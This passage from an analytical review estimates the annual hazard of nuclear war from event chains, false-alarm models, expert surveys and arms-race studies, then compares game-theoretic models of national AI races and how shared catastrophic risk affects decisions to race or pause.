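The upper bound also applies to the past, when there were fewer nuclear powers and different weapons. It would be a poor guide to next year's risk if the rivalry had recently become much more dangerous.

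### Chains of events from crisis to war

Near misses contain information that a count of wars leaves out. Hellman's example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which had no fatal crashes before July 2000. But its tyres had failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than 10% of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. The crash that July began with a burst tyre and a ruptured tank. An analyst could have seen the danger beforehand by studying how often tyres failed and tanks were punctured.

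In 2008 Hellman applied this reasoning to nuclear deterrence. He considered only wars that would start with a crisis over Cuba, and divided the route into four steps:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event that could start a crisis | 6% a year | 6% a year | Three in 50 years |
| The event leads to a major crisis | 1/3 | 1/3 | One of the three did |
| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10% | 50% | Views of people involved in 1962 |
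| Full-scale nuclear war follows | 10% | 50% | Implied by his overall range |
| All four steps | 0.02% a year | 0.5% a year | |

The three events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis.

For the third step, Hellman relied on what American leaders had said about 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1%. Hellman discounted Bundy's view because the Americans had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet forces on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to raise Bundy's figure, but nobody knows by how much. Leaving it at 1% would reduce the low estimate of the annual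 hazard to 0.002%.

Hellman called his range a lower bound because it left out every route to war except Cuba, but that holds only if the numbers for the Cuban route aren't too high.

Hellman's later estimate is about 1% a year, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%. He based it on one major crisis in 66 years, or about 1.5% a year. Even with Kennedy's odds of war, that rate gives an annual hazard of only 0.5% to 0.8%, so the 1% figure is right only if there are other routes to war or crises are more dangerous than Kennedy thought. Hellman does describe other routes, such as a 1999 incident in Kosovo in which a British general refused an American general's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. The larger difficulty is that a rate estimated from one event is very uncertain, with a 95% range from one such crisis every 12 years to one every 2,600.

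Searching the archives for more close calls would help somewhat. Bennett, who wrote another chapter in the same study as Hellman, points out that the known cases are a biased and incomplete sample because governments keep many records secret. He thinks a fuller list could help set a lower bound on the risk. But each newly discovered close call would also be another case in which something prevented war, so the chance of war per close call might fall as more were found.

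### False alarms

In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) looked in more detail at a single route to war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for a nuclear attack and launches what it believes is a counter-attack.

In the American system, warning officers hold a first conference when one type of sensor, such as a satellite, detects a possible attack. Between 1977 and 1983 they held 43 to 255 of these a year. If a second type of sensor, such as radar, seems to confirm the attack, the officers hold a more serious conference, which happened either twice a year or not at all. Only an alarm that still looks convincing reaches the president, who must then decide whether to launch before incoming missiles could disrupt a coordinated reply.

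No American false alarm is known to have reached that last stage, but a Russian one did in 1995, when a Norwegian research rocket looked like an American missile. Barrett and colleagues assumed that standards of evidence fall during a crisis, so that a single alarm could reach the leader if officers failed to explain it in time.

They gave each uncertain quantity a range of values and had a computer draw 10,000 combinations. The annual chance of a crisis, for example, could be anywhere from 0 to 6%, with 2% the most likely. They ran the model under two assumptions about leaders:

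| Annual chance of inadvertent nuclear war | Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Leaders believe alarms only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if both keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both lower their alert levels half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

Moving the submarines reduces the risk because their missiles would take longer to arrive, which gives officers more time to find out that an alarm is false.

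The ranges are wide because no leader has ever launched missiles in response to a false alarm, so Barrett and colleagues had to estimate the chance from alarms that did not lead to a launch. Their method starts by treating every probability of a launch as equally likely. After a single alarm without a launch, it gives an average chance of one in three. They also note that their alarm counts were about 30 years old and that their estimate of how often crises occur may be too high. The model also leaves out many other ways the system could fail.

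The benefits of the two policies partly reflect the model's assumptions. Lowering alert levels half the time cuts the risk by about half because the model assumes that a country on low alert will not launch and that its rival can't tell when it is on low alert. The model also fixes the chance of a crisis, so neither policy can calm the rival or tempt it to attack. Barrett and colleagues mention that, outside the model, a country could exploit its rival's belief that its submarines were far away and bring them close for a surprise attack.

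Their first median, 0.9%, is almost the same as Hellman's 1%. This is weaker support than it seems, because they took the chance of a crisis from Hellman's work and his estimate covers all routes to nuclear war, not just false alarms. A later paper, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), covers more of those routes. It sets out scenarios for how a war could begin and links them to a set of historical incidents.

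### What experts and forecasters expect

Another approach is to ask people for a probability. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Bridget Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran the survey between March and August 2024. Participants estimated the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period.

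The median specialist answered 5%, or about 0.25% a year. The median superforecaster answered 1%, or about 0.05% a year. The specialists disagreed widely, with a quarter of them answering 1% or less and another quarter answering 18.5% (roughly 1% a year) or more. The median in a separate sample of 401 members of the public was 10%.

Earlier surveys asked about other events. In 2005, for example, the median of 79 security experts polled for the American senator Richard Lugar was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. The next table puts the main estimates on the same scale, though the events differ:

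| Source | Event | Annual chance | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale nuclear war after a Cuban crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% | 0.4% to 10% |
| Hellman, later chapter | Major nuclear war | 0.3% to 3% | 6% to 46% |
| Barrett and colleagues, higher-risk case | Inadvertent war between the United States and Russia | 0.02% to 7% | 0.4% to 77% |
| Lugar survey, median | Any nuclear attack | 2.2% | 36% |
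| Specialists, 2024, middle half | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% to 1% | 1% to 18% |
| Superforecasters, 2024, middle half | More than 10 million deaths | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.1% to 2% |

The Lugar figure should be higher than the others because it covers even a single bomb set off by terrorists. Even among estimates for very large wars, the highest annual figure is several hundred times the lowest.

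The superforecasters' record may not carry over to forecasts of nuclear war. Bridget Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for forecasters' skill comes from questions settled within one to six months. Nobody has shown that the same people can predict rare events 20 years ahead. The specialists' estimates may be too high, if people who think nuclear war is likely are more inclined to make a career of studying it. The specialists also came mainly from the United States, Western Europe and South Asia, with very few from East Asia.

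The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has since run a pilot study comparing skilled forecasters with subject experts on nuclear use and the escalation that might follow, and treats the amount of disagreement as one sign of how uncertain the forecasts are.

Participants in the 2024 survey also estimated how particular events before 2030 would change their forecasts. The median specialist thought there was a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan and that an invasion would multiply the risk of catastrophe by about 2.3. For someone who held both views, more than half of the total risk would lie in futures where China invades. Specialists estimated that a conflict between Russia and the United States with more than 500 deaths in a year would roughly triple the risk. By contrast, the median participant would not change the forecast after an accidental nuclear explosion, and about 15% would lower it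 because an accident might frighten governments into being more careful. This suggests that specialists attribute most of the danger to conflict between rivals, although an event could raise their forecasts by revealing danger that already existed as well as by adding to it.

### How much experts think policies would help

For policies, participants had to consider only what the policy itself would cause. The table shows the median cut in the risk of catastrophe by 2045:

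| Policy | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications among all nuclear powers | 25% | 15% |
| Reviews by every nuclear power of how accidental or mistaken use could happen | 20% | 10% |
| Joint risk assessment for AI in nuclear command systems, with a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% |
| All nuclear powers ratify the nuclear test ban | 10% | 5% |
| An end to the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike | 10% | 3% |
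| A ban on producing material for nuclear weapons | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

Most participants thought that each policy would reduce the risk, but some expected the opposite. For example, 8% of the specialists and 11% of the superforecasters believed that ending the president's sole authority would make catastrophe more likely, because the United States might respond too slowly or its threats might become less believable. Participants also disagreed about an American promise not to use nuclear weapons first, though most expected it to have no effect.

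The expected benefits are small in absolute terms. The median specialist thought the crisis network would lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points through 2045, or about 0.04 points a year. The choice between silos and submarines depended on a difference of 0.16 points a year, about four times as large. The median superforecaster expected the network to reduce the risk by 0.1 points over the whole period.

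These beliefs are about policies that mostly aim to reassure everyone. The survey's questions are a useful model for assessing a new missile, but its answers are of little use for that, because a missile may deter and provoke at the same time.

### What the reviews of these methods recommend

The National Academies had more confidence in comparing options than in estimating the overall risk. The second phase of their study led to a classified report, and they published a shortened version in 2024. Secrecy also limits outside analysis. Barrett and colleagues used alarm counts from before 1984 because the American warning command stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. Analysts with access to newer counts could improve that part of the model, but they would know no more than anyone else about how often a false alarm leads to war.

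Scouras concludes in *Reflections* that historical case studies, expert judgement, chains of events and the theory of complex systems each help in estimating the likelihood of war, but none is sufficient alone. Combining them makes sense, but an analyst should avoid counting the same evidence several times, since Hellman's chains, the false-alarm model and many of the specialists' explanations all draw on the Cuban missile crisis.

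### Do arms races and rivalry make war more likely?

Conventional wars are common enough to count, so political scientists have used them to test whether competition itself is dangerous. Michael Wallace published the best-known count in 1979. He took 99 serious disputes between great powers from the nineteenth century to 1965 and measured how fast both sides' military spending had been growing beforehand:

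| | Ended in war | Did not end in war | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race before the dispute | 23 | 5 | 82% |
| No arms race | 3 | 68 | 4% |

Paul Diehl challenged Wallace's count in 1983. Wallace had divided wars with many participants into pairs of states, so the two world wars made up a large share of his 26 wars. If Germany's rivals joined the same war because they were allied, their separate wars with Germany were not independent evidence. Wallace's arms-race score also multiplied the two states' growth rates, so one state arming very fast could produce a high score without much response from the other.

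Diehl combined the linked disputes and counted a build-up only if both states had increased spending by at least 8% a year for three years. Only 25% of disputes that followed a build-up ended in war, and 10 of his 13 wars began without a build-up.

Susan Sample revisited the disagreement in 1997, using both Wallace's and Diehl's measures, and found that disputes were more likely to become wars during a mutual build-up. In some of the cases Diehl had counted as peaceful, the same states went to war within the next five years. But the connection between build-ups and war among major powers largely disappears after 1945. Nuclear deterrence may explain this, but there have been too few wars between major powers since then to rule out chance. Either way, Wallace's 82% is no guide to a rivalry between nuclear powers today.

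All three counts also start with disputes, so they leave out any effect an arms race has on how often disputes occur. Suppose that 100 years of rivalry without an arms race produce 20 disputes and 3 wars, while 100 years with an arms race produce only 8 disputes and 2 wars because both sides are more cautious. The share of disputes that end in war rises from 15% to 25%, even though wars have become rarer. A researcher who looks only at disputes would conclude that the arms race made war more likely.

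Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison dealt with this problem in 2005 by looking for arms races among pairs of states that regarded each other as rivals, whether or not they were in a dispute. They found that arms races were followed by more disputes and more wars. This is better evidence against the view that arming usually keeps the peace, because it includes the years in which a successful threat would have prevented a dispute.

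Diehl and Gary Goertz compared rivalries of different lengths. They called a rivalry *enduring* if two states had at least six militarised disputes over at least 20 years. Enduring rivalries made up about 5% of the pairs they studied between 1816 and 1992, but accounted for roughly half of the wars. About 59% of enduring rivalries included at least one war, compared with about 16% of pairs that had only one or two disputes.

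The difference may come mainly from the number of disputes. If each dispute had a 12% chance of leading to war, six disputes would have a 54% chance of leading to at least one war, and many enduring rivals had more than six. A long rivalry could therefore be dangerous even if each of its disputes is no more likely to lead to war than any other dispute, just as the annual hazard builds up over time. However, the result is less surprising given the definition, because a pair of states must have repeated disputes to count as an enduring rivalry.

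### States that expect war both arm and fight

The most serious objection to all of this work is that the same quarrel may cause governments both to arm and to fight. Governments arm when they expect a war, and they often have good reason to expect one.

Arms races can seem to raise the risk of war even when they have no effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the example, half of all pairs of states have a serious quarrel. Of these, 80% have an arms race and 40% go to war. Among the other half, 10% have an arms race and 5% go to war. Arming has no effect, so within each half the states that arm are no more likely to fight than those that don't. Even so, war follows 36% of the arms races and only 11% of the cases without one, so arms races seem to triple the risk.

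Researchers can reduce the error by comparing states with similar quarrels. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison partly do this by studying only rivals. But rivalries have better and worse periods, and historians often can't tell what a government privately expected. A minister who expects the neighbouring state to attack in two years will buy weapons now. If the attack comes, the records will show an arms race followed by a war.

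The error can also run in the opposite direction, making weapons look less useful than they are. A government may arm mainly against the rivals it hopes to deter, and succeed in deterring them. The most dangerous rivalries would then have both the largest build-ups and the most wars prevented.

A more convincing test would use build-ups that had nothing to do with the rival, such as purchases that followed a sudden fall in the price of weapons. Such build-ups are hard to find, so existing studies can't show how much the danger would fall if one side stopped buying weapons. They do support treating a long, heavily armed rivalry as a warning sign.

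### From the hazard to the choice

The historical record is even less useful for estimating a change in the hazard than for estimating the hazard itself. If the true hazard were 0.5% a year, researchers would need about 1,600 years of comparable rivalries, with about eight wars, to estimate it to within a factor of two. They would need about 26,000 years of rivalry under each option to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction from 0.5% to 0.34%, roughly what the submarines had to achieve.

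Analysts can instead reason about how a policy would reduce the risk. Barrett and colleagues could estimate the effect of moving submarines farther away because a longer missile flight time gives officers more time to check an alarm. Such estimates usually give the share of the risk that a policy would remove, such as a quarter or a half. People seem to agree more easily on that share than on the size of the risk. The typical specialist and the typical superforecaster differed by a factor of five on the danger of nuclear catastrophe, but by less than a factor of two on the share that a crisis network would remove.

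A proportional estimate is enough to rank two options if they have the same direct risk. If the calmer option has a higher direct risk, the ranking also depends on the absolute level of the hazard. Suppose a new weapon would reduce the annual hazard by 25% but add a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. Over 20 years, someone who puts the hazard at 0.25%, as the median specialist does, should accept the weapon, because it lowers the total risk from about 4.9% to 4.6%. Someone who puts it at 0.05%, like the median superforecaster, should refuse, because the weapon would raise the total from about 1.0% to 1.7%.

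## How do models of AI races treat danger shared by both sides?

In the missile examples, an option's direct risk *d* depended only on the weapon. The rival could affect the annual hazard *h*, but not the chance that a warhead would go off in its depot. In a race to build advanced AI, competition can also raise *d*, because developers can finish sooner if they test less, and a powerful system that nobody has tested properly may cause a catastrophe.

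*Loss of control*, the outcome in which humans can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system, would threaten everyone, including the country that built the system and its rivals. A state that stays out of the race therefore still faces the direct risk from its rival's programme.

Nuclear physicists had a similar worry in 1942, when Edward Teller thought that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations were flawed, but some concern lasted until the first test in 1945. As Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recount in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the United States went ahead partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was also developing a bomb.

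Researchers use models of AI races to study how much safety a competitor will give up for speed. In the models below, players can hurry, wait or take precautions, but they can't attack a rival to stop its programme.

### How competition lowers safety

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

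Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. All of the danger in this model comes from the rivalry, because a team with no competitors would have nothing to gain from hurrying and would choose complete safety.

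Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows any capabilities, including its own. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but it adds a one-point chance of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk is zero.

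If each team knows its own capability, a weak team can see that it will probably lose unless it hurries. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The stronger team always wins, but sometimes both teams are weak, so even the winner has chosen a low safety level. The average risk of disaster is one in three.

Now suppose everyone knows that the two teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.1. To overtake, the weaker team has to choose a safety level more than 0.4 below the leader's. With so much enmity, it would do this even if its own AI were very likely to fail. The leader can discourage it only by lowering its own safety to 0.4, so that the weaker team would have to take no precautions at all to overtake. The leader wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is about 42%.

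The table applies the formulas to other cases, with µ = 2 throughout:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These figures show how the risk depends on the conditions of the race, but they are not forecasts, since nobody can measure µ or *e* for a real race. More enmity always increases the risk. More teams usually increase it too, but they can lower it if skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability, because a strong and therefore careful team is then more likely to win. With *e* = 1 and µ = 8, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 1.6% with five.

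Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, since it depends mainly on the technology. Their best suggestion for raising it is to favour lines of research in which cutting corners saves little time. With two teams, full information and *e* = 1, raising µ from 2 to 4 lowers the risk from 42% to 23%.

A 2026 working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn similarly concludes that a harmful outcome becomes more likely as more firms compete. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes their model, in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety, and each devotes a larger share to speed as more firms enter.

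In this model, limiting computing power and other resources doesn't always improve safety. When there are few firms, giving them more resources can make them safer, because they can put more into precautions without falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't produce this result, because each unit of safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. If the newer model is right about how firms use extra resources, a government that wants safer firms might do better to limit the number of firms than their resources.

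### Leaders, laggards and what they know

In real races, one side is often ahead and both can wait. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model this by giving each of two states a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3, which may rise each period. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches level 3 can deploy the technology with no risk of disaster.

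In this model, winning is worth 0, losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, and a disaster is worth −1. Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys its only version of the technology, it has a 39% chance of winning the race, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of achieving nothing useful and losing. If enmity is 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 and deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.5 × 0.6, or −0.41, so the laggard deploys. If enmity is 0.2, waiting is worth −0.20 and deploying is worth −0.21, so it waits. It also waits when enmity is 0.6 if its technology is so poor that it has only a 4% chance of winning.

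When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, catching up can reduce the danger to both sides. A laggard that caught up would know more about the same technology. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, the chance that an attempt causes a disaster falls from 11% to 1% when a state uses a version one step below the best it can build. The laggard would also have a fair chance of reaching the safe level first. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, it would deploy nothing unless it caught up, so a closer race is more dangerous.

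In this model, safety research could also make a disaster more likely. In a calculation with enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, they can instead settle on holding back until the laggard catches up, and then use a weaker version. Research that lowered the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall risk by ending this restraint, much as better brakes can lead drivers to go faster. Larger improvements would still reduce the risk, and so would small ones if the states were already deploying their most powerful version.

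The danger also depends on what each side knows about the other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) point out in *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* that a state that overestimates its rival may spend too much on capability and too little on safety. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk.

Learning a rival's capability raises the danger when the two sides turn out to be close and the race is *decisive*, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Close rivals then cut safety drastically to gain that lead. Trager and his co-authors find that in less decisive races, public information about capabilities is safer than private information, because the benefit of discovering a large gap outweighs the harm from discovering a small one.

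This differs from most of the results in the table above, where information made matters worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, which makes the race as decisive as possible. If the capabilities are 0.1 apart and *e* = 1, the leader has a 90% chance of causing a disaster, while a gap of 1 or more lets it be completely safe. Even in their model, public information sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams and both µ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Whether governments should reveal their progress thus depends on how much a narrow lead in AI is worth, and researchers disagree about that.

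### Accelerating as a national decision

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduce the race to one choice. Two countries are developing *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Each can stay on a baseline path or accelerate by diverting resources from reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI, and it gets a payoff of *A* while the other gets *B*.

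If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, each loses *c*. A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) but loses *c*.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so that accelerating alone is worth an extra 16 before the shared cost. The table shows what a country can expect, using these invented numbers:

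| Shared cost | Country's choice | Rival stays on baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Baseline | 60 | 34 |
| 10 | Accelerate | 66 | 50 |
| 25 | Baseline | 60 | 19 |
| 25 | Accelerate | 51 | 35 |

With a shared cost of 10, the country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, but they would have got 60 each by staying on the baseline path. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side gains by not cooperating, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

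With a shared cost of 25, the country does best to match its rival, so both staying on the baseline and both accelerating are equilibria. This is a *coordination game*, and the race becomes one when *c* rises above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which is 16 in the example.

Restraint still requires some trust that the rival will hold back too. When *c* is 25, the country should accelerate if it thinks there is more than a 36% chance that its rival will. When *c* is 100, the threshold is 84%. These thresholds are critical risks like the one in Ellsberg's model of nuclear attack, except that the hostile act is accelerating rather than attacking. If the rival is sure to accelerate, restraint isn't worthwhile however high *c* is, because the country would incur *c* anyway.

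Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Both earn some income from ordinary AI in the meantime, and each can threaten to accelerate for good if the other ever does. Suppose a country earns 5 in each round without AGI if both stay on the baseline, 8 if it accelerates alone and 3 if both accelerate. The shared cost is 10, the value that made the single game a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an agreement to stay on the baseline is worth 105 in total to each country, and breaking it is worth about 83. At 70%, the values are about 62 and 64, so breaking the agreement is slightly better.

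An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant may therefore fail once both governments think it is close. The agreement also depends on each country being able to monitor the other, because neither can punish a breach it doesn't detect.

The shared cost covers misuse of AI, loss of control and instability between great powers, including escalation to conflict. Combining these keeps the model simple but mixes direct and competitive risk. Countries bear this cost only when AGI arrives, and the amount doesn't depend on which side is ahead or how threatened the other feels. A real war could begin before anyone had AGI, because one side was falling behind.

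Combining the dangers can also lead to odd advice. Suppose that 10 of the 25 points of shared loss come from the danger of war, and that a new crisis hotline removes them. The loss falls to 15, below the threshold of 16, and the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries that had been cooperating would both accelerate and end up with 45 points each instead of 60. This could happen if fear of war were holding the race back. But a hotline might also reduce enmity, which would make winning matter less, and a model that combines the dangers into one number cannot show that.

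### Why a worse catastrophe may not deter

In the RAND model, a large enough shared harm makes mutual restraint possible. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy.

In his model, each of two players can be the first to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it produces a value *V*, of which the player that comes second gets a share *S*. If it is unsafe, both players suffer damage *D*. The leader and the follower can expect

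*L* = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* and *F* = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. The player therefore deploys if *V* is greater than *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π].

Leading may still be a bad deal. A player that takes the damage into account comes out ahead only if *V* is greater than [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)π]. Between these two thresholds lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where a player deploys although it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose even more by coming second. In the next table, *I* is 10, π is 80% and the winner takes everything:

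| Damage to each player | Players deploy if *V* is above | Leader expects a gain if *V* is above | Both together gain if *V* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Greater damage leaves the threshold for deploying unchanged, but it widens the range of values for which deploying leaves the players worse off than if nobody had deployed. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found something similar for firms, which may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

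A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's can become more willing to deploy as the damage it fears from a disaster grows. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance of a safe outcome with its own system and 70% with the rival's. With damage of 50, it deploys if *V* is above 6.25 instead of 12.5, and with damage of 100 it would deploy a system worth nothing. If each side believes its own system is safer, at least one of them is wrong.

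Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait. In his model of an AI race, a player that waits faces the same danger from its rival's system.

This depends on the rival being certain to deploy. If the rival might hold back, waiting lowers the probability of disaster and the damage no longer cancels out. With damage of 200, a player deploys above a threshold of 12.5 if the rival is certain to deploy, 17.5 if the rival has a 90% chance of deploying, and 37.5 if that chance is 50%. If the rival is certain to wait, the threshold is 62.5, the same as in Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike. Tan's result therefore describes well a race that neither side believes it can stop, but it is a poor guide to how firmly governments should hold that belief.

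He is pessimistic about "warning shots", limited AI disasters that might frighten governments into cooperating, because a disaster that only raised estimates of *D* would not change the threshold. To change it, a disaster would have to alter the payoffs, for instance by leading governments to impose new rules.

One such rule would make developers post a bond that they forfeit if they deploy an AGI without independent safety certification. This cost falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel out. The bond has to equal twice the damage to each player to match what would be best for both together. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral for the end of civilisation, but thinks smaller sums would still help.

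The other remedy he considers is sharing the prize. With damage of 200 in the example, giving second place 44% of the prize is enough to close the gap. A government would have to trust a victorious rival to hand over nearly half the benefits of AGI when the rival least needed its goodwill.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain that might be easier to keep. The laggard gives up one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other technical discoveries. Under some conditions, both sides do better by keeping the bargain, so it needs no outside enforcement. If the rewards of being ahead are high, it works only when the gap between the rivals is within a certain range.

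### When a state would choose to pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a model of superintelligence to argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. There is no chance of catastrophe if a pausing state wins and a 15% chance if a racing state wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

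Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, *s* the safety level of a racing state (0.85) and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Racing gives a boost of *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ against a rival that pauses. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)](1 − exp(−*B*))*q* − 1

and if the rival races, it should still pause when

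*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)](exp(*B*) − 1)*q* − 1

The table shows how bad a catastrophe has to be for each kind of pause to pay. Unless it says otherwise, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1:

| Situation | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, smaller prize for winning (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
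| State ahead, with a 73% chance of winning | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| State behind, with a 27% chance of winning | 2.8 | 13.4 |

Two equal rivals both race if *C* is below 1.6. If *C* is above 8.9, both pause, even without trusting each other. Between those values, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria, as in the RAND model with a high shared cost.

Part of the disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues comes from the different payoffs for losing in the two models. With *W* at 1 and *C* at 0, coming second is as bad as a catastrophe, which corresponds to an enmity of *e* = 1 in the older model. The thresholds of 1.6 and 8.9 correspond to enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be half as bad as losing control of AI should therefore race, and one that thinks it would be a twentieth as bad should pause whatever its rival does. Even to reach the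 threshold of 1.6, leaders must see a large difference between defeat and catastrophe.

The higher threshold also depends on what Roussel and colleagues mean by a pause. In their model, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of finishing first, with a safe system. Such a pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium. If a paused state had no chance of winning, pausing against a racing rival would never be worthwhile, however large *C* became, because the shared damage would cancel out, as it does in Tan's model.

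A state that is far behind can prevent a pause. Suppose it has only a 5% chance of winning when both states make the same choice. The leader then prefers to pause at any cost of catastrophe (*C*), but racing raises the laggard's chance to 19%, and the laggard does better to race until *C* reaches about 3.9. Stafford and colleagues found that a laggard with so little chance of winning would probably give up. The results differ because a failed attempt in their model can still cause a disaster, while Roussel and colleagues count only the danger from the winner's system. In the latter model, the laggard risks little by racing because its system adds danger only if it wins, which is unlikely.

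Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious cost. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but a government can pay for safety tests and still care more about winning. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be developed safely. Their affiliation is a reason to check the evidence about governments' attitudes carefully, though it doesn't affect the mathematics.

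### Which game describes the race?

People who call the race a prisoner's dilemma usually mean that each country will develop AI as fast as it can, even if both would prefer to slow down. Roussel and colleagues reply that this is only one possibility. They cite earlier work by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, and by Robin Young, that describes the race as a *trust dilemma*. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only because it fears that the other will race.

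In a prisoner's dilemma, a government would keep racing even if it knew its rival had stopped, so an agreement needs penalties or rewards strong enough to change the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, convincing evidence that the rival had stopped would be enough for the government to stop too.

The models lead to different games mainly because they make different assumptions about a state that holds back:

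| Model | Can a state that holds back still finish first? | Does its restraint reduce the danger if the rival hurries? | What does a worse catastrophe change? |
|---|---|---|---|
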